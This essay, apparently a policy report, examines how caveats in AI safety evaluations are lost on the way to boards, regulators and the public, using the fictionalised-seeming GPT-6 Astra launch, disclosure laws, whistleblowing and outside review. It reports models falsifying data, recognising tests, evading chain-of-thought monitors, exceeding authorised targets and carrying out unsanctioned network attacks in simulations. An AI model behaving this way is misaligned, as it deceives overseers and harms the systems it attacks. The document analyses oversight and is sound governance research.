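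The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. The decision-maker shows that they can reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. For the network test, a prediction question might be "What would you decide if the model broke into two of ten new networks?" Other exercises include defending the case without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI.

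The most useful part of the briefing for preserving caveats is a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they grasp the point and whether the decision depends on it. For example, a director may be unable to explain how correlation between attempts affects the upper bound, but know that it could lift the bound above the threshold. That director can reasonably rely on the tester for the calculation, but has to state and justify this reliance. If the decision depends on something the director doesn't understand, that is a reason to get an explanation or postpone the vote.

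Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, one of them about a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They wrote such statements and devised tests for them, but did not give the tests to real decision-makers. The full method covers five abilities for each of four subjects, and these 20 parts are far too many for most board meetings. One prediction question and a short register would provide much of the benefit, though nobody has tested that version either.

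### The bin Laden estimates

Giving leaders more information about uncertainty can also confuse them. In the spring of 2011, American intelligence officers thought Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound they had found in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They gave President Obama estimates of the probability that ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. Obama told his advisers that the odds were about fifty-fifty. He later complained to the journalist Mark Bowden that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

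The officers had mostly seen the same evidence about whether bin Laden was in the compound, but their estimates differed. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the chance at 60 percent. He explained to Obama that people's estimates depended on their experience, and that those who had lived through the failure over Iraq's weapons were more cautious. He also said the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden being in the compound. Morell's explanation of why the estimates differed was probably more useful to Obama than any of the numbers.

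In a 2015 analysis of the episode, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single figure, which is clearer for the decision-maker and logically no different. They thought a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how much new information might change the figure. Obama's fifty-fifty was lower than most of the estimates he had heard, so he appears to have replaced a confusing set of numbers with a single, less accurate one. He ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was there, though one success can't show which estimate was best.

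Suppose three reviewers at an AI company put the chance that a model is over a threshold at 2, 4 and 25 percent, and the company should add strong safeguards if the chance is above 5 percent. A board that followed the majority would choose ordinary safeguards, but the average is about 10 percent, which calls for strong ones. If the board trusts the reviewers equally, it should use the average, because the expected damage rises in proportion to the probability. The briefing page could give the average, the reason for the disagreement and a way to resolve it, for example, "The chance is about 10 percent. One reviewer puts it at 25 percent because she thinks a better prompt would work. We could find out in two weeks."

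The directors should still hear about the dissenter. Reporting 2, 4 and 25 percent as 10 without the second sentence would be another case of uncertainty absorption, and they would not know that a two-week test might settle the matter.

### Summaries written by AI

AI models can now write the one-page brief, and people who prepare board papers have an obvious reason to let them. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) tested how well models keep the limits of a scientific finding. They had ten models write 4,900 summaries of abstracts and full articles from leading journals, then checked whether each summary claimed more than the original.

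They looked for changes such as turning "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". The same change would turn "The July version failed all 60 attempts with one prompt" into "The model fails to break into corporate networks". The new sentence is shorter and reads better, but it omits the version, the number of attempts and the prompt.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of their summaries. The models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation compared with human experts' summaries of medical articles. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, and the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones. Anthropic's Claude models did comparatively well, so overgeneralising is not inevitable.

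The study covers models released up to early 2025. Models from late 2026 are far more capable, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with them. The old error rates are therefore a poor guide to current models, but given the trend that Peters and Chin-Yee found, greater capability alone does not prove that the problem has gone. The study also used journal articles, which state their limits in fairly standard ways. An evaluation report with its main caveat on page 68 might be harder to summarise faithfully.

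A company can also test AI summaries in a way it can't test human ones, by producing 50 from the same report and counting how many include the decisive caveat. If 10 leave it out, the company can change the instructions or the report before anything goes to the board. Until a company has these figures for its own reports, it is safest to have the model copy the decisive caveat word for word and shorten only the rest, and then to have the tester approve the page like any other draft.

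## Reporting to regulators and the public

Most outsiders can't question the people who brief a company's directors, as the directors can, so they have to rely on what the company publishes. California, the European Union and New York have each set a minimum for what the largest developers must report. Their rules differ in whether they require a summary, the evidence behind it, or the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

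### What the laws ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. When one of these developers releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

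Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the same companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 therefore requires only summaries in both places, not the underlying evidence. In the invented network test, "The model failed all 60 attempts on simulated networks" could plausibly pass as a summary of the results. The law doesn't specifically require the company to add that it used one prompt and no extra tools.

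The main protection against a summary like that is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No court appears to have decided how much a summary can leave out before it misleads.

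The European Union asks developers to report much more, but mostly to regulators rather than the public. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office around the time it releases a model. The report must include the evaluation results, an explanation of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more.

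Five sample transcripts can reveal some problems but miss others. In the invented coding-agent test, the model wrote in 60 of its 500 runs that the set-up looked artificial. Five random transcripts would have a 47 percent chance of including at least one of those 60. The AI Office would need about two dozen for a 95 percent chance, so the right to ask for more is important.

The Model Report also has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The Code requires a public version only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks. That version can be a summary with only a high-level description of the results and safeguards. Those conditions are the most useful caveat in the report, but they may therefore reach only the AI Office.

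A company also has to keep the report current. OpenAI has committed to deciding at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Following an exception in the Code, it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. But a planned release may not happen. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI had just shelved the launch of a new version of Astra because it failed the company's own safety tests.

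New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep enough detail about their tests for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and the amended version appears to have dropped this requirement. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

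| | California (SB 53) | EU Code of Practice | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public gets | Summaries of risk assessments and results | A summary, where the public needs one | Much the same as in California |
| Regulator gets | Summaries of internal-use assessments | Full Model Report | Much the same as in California |
| Underlying evidence | Not required | Results, methods and samples, to the AI Office | Apparently not required |
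| Conditions that would overturn the conclusion | Not required | Required, to the AI Office | Apparently not required |

### Three caveats from the Astra launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with three documents of very different lengths. The company does not appear to have published its European Model Report on Astra, so outsiders can compare only these. The longest is the system card, which OpenAI followed with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the Astra card in seven points. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, is probably the version most customers and journalists read, and it introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

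OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a test of attacking software, and planted an easier way to get the answer. To use it, the model had to attack part of the test's own infrastructure, which was outside its assignment. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often did this, while Astra never did. In the announcement, OpenAI reported without caveats that Astra went beyond the authorised target "in 0% of cases".

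In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings". It explained that the test provided limited evidence about other tasks because it used two planted services in unusually difficult challenges. The two documents also give different rates for the older model's attacks on the planted services, 48 percent in the announcement and 55.4 percent in the card.

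According to the card's change log, OpenAI added some of this caution after launch, when it expanded its discussion of the limitations of its alignment evaluations on September 9. This improved the card, and recording the change in a dated log was good practice. But most news coverage of a model appears in its first few days, and journalists have little reason to reopen the card a week later.

The caveat about test awareness fared worst. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also found that Astra wrote about being in a test in 41 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide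 substantial evidence about the model’s alignment or misalignment".

Test awareness does not appear in the announcement's main text or in the safety overview. The overview is almost identical to the system card's opening summary, but it lacks the summary's sentence pointing readers to this limitation. OpenAI probably added that sentence to the system card on September 9 without updating the overview. If so, anyone who links to the overview is still passing on the older version.

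The third caveat weakened gradually. OpenAI uses other models to monitor Astra's written reasoning, or chain of thought. The card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour less reliably than the previous model's did, both when testers encouraged Astra to evade monitoring and, on average, when they didn't. OpenAI's safety overview described these findings as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", meaning tests that encouraged evasion. Its announcement said they were "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring". Without "largely", a reader could reasonably conclude that the problem arises only when someone asks Astra to evade monitoring.

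| Caveat | System card, as revised | Safety overview | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero attacks in one test | Limited evidence about other tasks | No figure, but Astra is "stronger at" staying within scope | "0% of cases", with no limits |
| Test awareness | Rates, and Apollo's doubts about its own results | Absent | Absent from the main text |
| Reasoning is harder to monitor | True with and without encouragement to evade | "Largely" from tests that encouraged evasion | From tests that asked for evasion |

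OpenAI's announcement did tell customers that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which it could have left to the card, and it linked to the card for details. Still, all three changes made the model look safer. By contrast, when OpenAI condensed its findings on Astra's cyber abilities, it lost caveats that had made the model look less dangerous. A company that has just announced strong cyber safeguards has little reason to play down the abilities that justify them, but it has a clear reason to emphasise the model's good behaviour. Three caveats from one launch are too few to show that anyone intended this pattern.

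The claim to have the world's most aligned model has even less support. The announcement's table of alignment results has six rows, and only one, a test of computer use, includes figures for another company's models. Astra did best on that test, with misaligned outcomes in 2.4 percent of cases, compared with 9.5 percent for the nearest competitor.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

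This seems to conflict with the announcement's statement that Astra is more likely than earlier models to respect boundaries implied by its surroundings. However, Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI didn't know how much this suspicion had influenced the model. AISI did at least put "in simulations" in its headline, so people who repeat the headline also repeat that caveat.

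### Whether the results support the conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, argued more broadly in 2025 that companies' reports on dangerous-capability evaluations mostly did not support the claim that their models were safe. He said the companies published results, often strong ones, but rarely explained why those results meant a model was below a dangerous level or what would have changed their minds.

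His examples included OpenAI's report on o3. The company had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, meaning they were still below its High threshold. It published scores from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. One test was becoming too easy to be informative, and on the others o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think that o3 was still below the threshold, but a reader couldn't infer them from these scores.

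Stein-Perlman also thought that weak elicitation made many scores too low. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. He argued that outsiders couldn't tell how many other results would change that much.

Some readers disagreed with parts of this. One defended Anthropic's high thresholds because short tests reveal little about long projects that depend on memory, but agreed that the company should explain its reasoning. Another asked who gets to decide what counts as a good evaluation. A third supported the point about elicitation and said that skilled users could find previously unknown software flaws with Claude Sonnet 4. None of these replies provided the explanations that Stein-Perlman had found missing. The same year's reports also received low scores under the STREAM standard,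 which suggests that he had not picked unusual cases.

The Astra card withstands scrutiny better. OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical cyber threshold and treated the model as High for biology, so it made no claim of safety in either area that the test results had to support. Counting refusals as successes in the biological tests also removed one cause of low scores, but weak prompts or too few attempts could still have lowered them.

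OpenAI now explains much of its reasoning about alignment. It identifies tests that it built after Astra's training ended, because the model can't have learned to pass those in particular. It also checked whether test awareness could explain one of its main results. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Among tasks in which neither model wrote about being tested, the reduction was about 57 percent. Test awareness that Astra put into words therefore doesn't seem to account for the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

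But Stein-Perlman's question about what would change a company's mind remains partly unanswered. OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit, so a director or regulator who wanted to hold the company to this commitment wouldn't know when to object.

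OpenAI's case for releasing Astra is also weaker than its separate results suggest. The company accepts weaker monitoring because the alignment results are good. Test awareness casts doubt on those results, and the usual way to measure test awareness is to read the model's chain of thought, which Astra controls better than its predecessor did. Each of the three caveats therefore makes the others more serious. The card does contain evidence that doesn't depend on the chain of thought, including that monitors shown only the model's actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement omits one of the caveats and doesn't mention that the three are connected.

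### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson publicly resigned from OpenAI a month after the Astra launch. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described him as the former leader of transparency work on the safety team.

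Robinson gave his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic. He objected that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear, because the failures grow as the models become more capable. He thought AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that no single mistake could cause a disaster. He called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company, rushing from one launch to the next, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

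OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin reported that the company also told Bloomberg it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The cancelled launch of the new Astra version that same week supports OpenAI's claim that it holds models back.

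In the passages that these outlets quoted, Robinson criticized the company's pace and culture but did not accuse anyone of removing caveats from the reports he oversaw. The closest he seems to have come was to say, according to a Chinese-language retelling (新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*), that companies can't be sure a model with high scores in safety tests will behave well in use. That is a doubt about what the tests can show, and OpenAI expresses a similar one in the Astra card.

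Readers may have missed some caveats because the work was rushed, which would fit his account, the card's late revision and Apollo's three days of testing. But companies also revise documents because readers ask good questions, and nobody has published the drafts that would show what OpenAI knew on September 3.

### Reasons for leaving things out

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. If a report explains exactly which step in growing a virus the model failed at, an attacker could learn what other help to look for. Prompts and training methods can be trade secrets. A published test may also become useless, because later models' training data can include descriptions of it. For example, OpenAI revealed in the Astra card that one of its planted targets was an internal registry of software packages. A future model trained on this information might recognise that such a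 target was planted.

Few of the caveats that would change a decision are dangerous to publish, though. Disclosing that a model was tested "with one prompt and no added tools" gives an attacker almost no help. If a particular tool would double the model's success rate, the company can publish the size of the gain and keep the tool secret. Concerns about misuse and trade secrets justify withholding methods, but rarely the direction and rough size of an error.

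SB 53 allows companies to redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules work well for a document written in full and then cut. But the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments, and leaving a caveat out of a summary isn't a redaction. On a plain reading, the company doesn't have to mark or explain the omission.

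The European arrangement deals with this better, because the AI Office can compare the public summary with a nearly complete report. It may not do so routinely, because its staff have many reports to read.

### Liability and boilerplate

Fear of lawsuits is the hardest reason to judge, because it could lead a company to publish too few caveats or too many, and either would leave readers worse informed. A lawyer might advise against publishing "a skilled attacker might do better than our set-up", since a victim could later quote it as proof that the company knew of the risk. Or the lawyer might want 40 such warnings, so that no one could claim the company had hidden anything.

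Drug labels show how far defensive warnings can go. In 2011, Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Patrick Ryan counted the side effects listed on more than 5,000 American drug labels and found an average of about 70 per label. So many warnings bury the few that matter, as a tester's defensive caveats do. Legal caution is only part of the explanation, because manufacturers have other reasons for long lists, including regulation.

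Evidence from company reports to investors is more encouraging. Since 1995, American securities law has protected companies from some lawsuits over wrong forecasts if they published "meaningful cautionary statements" with the forecasts. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard studied the risks that companies disclosed. While disclosure was voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than others. After the regulator made disclosure compulsory in 2005, the other companies improved and the gap narrowed.

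Liability can therefore produce candour when the law rewards specific warnings. SB 53 encourages candour much less, because its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect a vague caveat as well as a precise one, and a penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. A legislature could borrow from securities law and protect a developer's statement only if the developer had published the main reason to doubt it in the same place. To qualify, the announcement would have had to follow "0% of cases" with the main reason to doubt that figure.

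### Uncertainty and public trust

Companies may also worry that the public will trust them less if they admit what they don't know. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020, in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. One experiment took place on the BBC News website, with readers of a real article.

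People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. It fell mainly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and a numerical range had little effect.

These results are reassuring for sampling error, which companies can easily report as a range. Weak elicitation and test awareness are usually described in words, which reduced trust more than ranges did, unless testers run extra comparisons to quantify them. The experiments also dealt mostly with public statistics. A company describing its own product starts with less trust, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with a system card.

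A later study by John Kerr and colleagues is closer to a company's situation, because it compared balanced messages with ones designed to persuade. British participants read about either Covid-19 vaccines or nuclear power. They found the balanced message at least as trustworthy as the persuasive one on vaccines, and more trustworthy on nuclear power. People who were initially sceptical or neutral trusted the balanced message more on both subjects.

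But the persuasive message won more support for nuclear power, even though readers trusted the message less. A company has good reason to put caveats in its announcements if it wants to be believed over many launches, but it may do better without them if it mainly wants customers for the model it is releasing that day.

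## Separate routes for dissent and outside review

If a company can win more customers by leaving out a caveat, it needs a way for the caveat to reach readers without going through the people who would leave it out. Readers could then get a second account of the same evidence from someone who didn't write the first, such as a dissenting colleague, an auditor, an employee with a complaint or an outside specialist.

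In the earlier example with four handovers, a caveat had a 66 percent chance of reaching the board. Suppose a reviewer reads the tester's own notes, reports straight to the directors and picks up 70 percent of the caveats. The board now misses a caveat only if both routes lose it, so the chance that it arrives rises to 90 percent:

1 − (0.34 × 0.30) ≈ 0.90

If the reviewer works from the advisory group's recommendation instead, about one caveat in five has already been lost over two handovers. The chance then rises only to 76 percent, and even a perfect reviewer couldn't raise it above 81 percent, because both routes rely on the same summary.

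A reviewer who depends on the company for a job, a contract or access to the next model may also fail by wording a caveat so gently that nobody acts on it. The table lists the usual routes, roughly from the least to the most independent of management.

| Route | Who writes | Who reads | What the writer can see | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed dissent | A colleague of the drafters | Everyone who gets the full report | Usually the drafters' evidence | The company |
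| US nuclear regulator's procedure | An employee, then a panel | Senior managers, sometimes the public | The agency's files | The agency |
| Internal audit | Auditors on the company's staff | The board | Company records | The company |
| Noncompliance report | Any employee | Named recipients, then the board | Whatever the employee has come across | The company |
| Protected disclosure | An employee | A public authority | Whatever the employee has come across | The authority, which may keep it confidential |
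| Review of a risk report | Outside specialists | The company and the public | The report, sometimes much more | The company, under some agreements |
| Embedded assessment | Outside specialists | The company and the public | Agreed systems, documents and staff | The company, through redactions |

### Dissent inside the organisation

A signed dissent attached to the main report is the cheapest of these. The State Department's dissent on Iraq reached every reader of the secret estimate this way. For the network test, a dissent could be very short:

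> I do not agree that the model is below the threshold. We used one prompt, and when I tried another, the model got further on two of the ten networks. Repeating the test would take two weeks.

The dissenter attaches a note to the report that identifies the disputed claim, gives a reason for disputing it and describes what would settle the dispute, so that an executive can act on the objection. The next person to shorten the report can still cut the note unless a rule requires them to keep its first sentence. Anthropic already sends internal feedback to its directors with each risk report, though its policy doesn't require employees to sign their objections or executives to answer them.

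The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, does require an answer to staff dissent. Its employees can refuse to endorse a document and have their reasons filed with it. They can also challenge an established position by submitting a "differing professional opinion". A manager then appoints a small panel, normally including someone from a list the employee proposes. The panel writes a report, a senior official decides, and the employee can appeal.

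Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in July 2013. He argued that nearby earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner had dealt with the problem. The panel disagreed. The Associated Press reported on his confidential dissent a few weeks before the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014.

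Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had studied his argument, which few dissenters in a company can count on. But he waited 14 months for it while the plant kept running. An AI company would need to answer within days. The people who judged his case also worked for the agency whose position he was challenging.

An internal audit function is further from the people who wrote the report. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has proposed that developers of the most capable models set one up. Internal auditors work for the company but are independent of its senior management and report directly to the board. Under his proposal, they would look for weak spots in how the company manages risk, give directors a more accurate picture of it, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. The EU's Code of Practice similarly asks companies to make someone responsible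 for giving this kind of assurance to the body that supervises management, and gives a head of internal audit as one example.

The fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002 shows why the line to the board matters. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, was investigating billions of dollars of ordinary costs that the company had booked as investments. The chief financial officer, one of her superiors, asked her to postpone the work. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and WorldCom soon admitted to misstating $3.8 billion.

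Accounting has settled rules, though, and Cooper could show that WorldCom had broken them. No such rules exist for how hard a tester should try to elicit a model's abilities, so an auditor would need to understand the tests well enough to argue about them. Schuett himself warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can spot bad practice.

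### Noncompliance reports and whistleblowers

Employees can also raise concerns themselves through a second route. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its safety policy, anonymously if they like. They can choose among recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect staff who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

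This channel is well designed for reporting broken rules, but leaving out a caveat often doesn't break one. The policy states an intention to be candid in risk reports but doesn't require anyone to put the decisive caveat in a summary, so a tester who notices that one is missing may not see this as noncompliance. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) suits doubtful cases better because it encourages staff to speak up even when they are unsure, though its section on misconduct still deals mainly with breaches of company policies and codes.

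California's SB 53 adds legal protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made a report every month and share reports with directors every quarter.

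Leaving out the phrase "with one prompt and no added tools" would rarely amount to a specific and substantial danger, but it could make a statement about catastrophic risk misleading, which the law forbids. An employee's complaint is therefore probably stronger if the caveat is missing from a public report than if it is missing from a slide.

Employees also have to believe they are safe. OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information. The researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety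 researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The effect on colleagues may be the same either way, because an employee often can't know in advance when raising a concern with an outsider will count as mishandling information.

The dismissals followed a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' systems, and drew attention to who had learned what about the break-ins. AI companies largely decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that for now they alone decide this, which is slightly too strong because a victim such as Hugging Face can publish what it knows, and the law requires companies to report some incidents to the authorities. But neither the victim nor the public can see the company's internal messages, so they can't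 establish which warnings reached executives or directors, or in what form.

Government testers can run into a similar limit. The UK's AI Security Institute found a weakness in the safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that the weakness was fixed.

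### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and other developers have made similar arrangements. The companies have usually kept some control over what the testers publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. In a note on an evaluation for OpenAI, METR said that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that the review hadn't led METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

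Anthropic's policy sets out more generous terms, which the company calls an experiment. Outside reviewers receive the risk report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The comments cover the quality of the reasoning, any key claims the reviewers disagree with, and whether the public redactions matter to the disagreement. Reviewers have to protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on continued work for AI companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewer.

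The company has to hold such a review only when it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge. Williams and Freund called these conditions narrow when the policy first set them out. The conditions also make the second route depend on the first. If the drafters lose a caveat and wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold, the company doesn't have to hold the review that could catch the mistake. The trust can still request a review of any report, but it first needs a reason to suspect that something is wrong.

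Anthropic has commissioned reviews without waiting for these conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August 2026 report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. Their reliance on Anthropic's internal version of the report as their only source was a more serious limit, because they could find weak arguments in it but had little chance of finding evidence that the drafters had left out.

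Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 had been low. But they disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold, which they thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

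Part of the difference came from a caveat the public had never seen. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

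A reader of the public sentence couldn't tell 1.97 from 1.2. The difference matters because 1.97 is close to two, and under Anthropic's policy a doubled rate of AI progress can meet the threshold for automated research if automation plausibly explains much of it. (The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' speed.) A number near a threshold seems to have been reduced to a statement about which side it was on. This doesn't look like simple bias towards good news, because the public version lost a reassuring caveat as well as a worrying one. An outsider who had read only the published report could not have noticed these losses.

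Anthropic let METR publish the disagreement but withheld much of the evidence for METR's wider findings. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

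Readers therefore got a conclusion without most of its evidence, another case of uncertainty absorption, here by the reviewer. The list of redactions makes this less harmful because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. METR had followed the same practice in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that report, it could say that no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted.

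Anthropic's policy does not require the company to reply to a reviewer who disagrees. The company could easily publish an answer to each disagreement, as the nuclear regulator does. Each answer would show whether the company had changed its mind, overruled the reviewer or ignored the point.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations.

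| Assessor | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports from a team of six over four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Alignment and monitoring assessments |
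| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work | Public report after six weeks, and a full version for a board committee |

OpenAI says outside evaluators' access can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible, depending on the assessment (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This brings them far closer to the tests than a finished report would, and Transluce examines the evaluations themselves, where many caveats begin.

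The company still limits what the assessors can examine and publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

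That last restriction could hide a great deal, since companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. But the unredacted findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take disputes there if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. The committee otherwise depends largely on management for information, so this may be the most valuable clause in the agreement.

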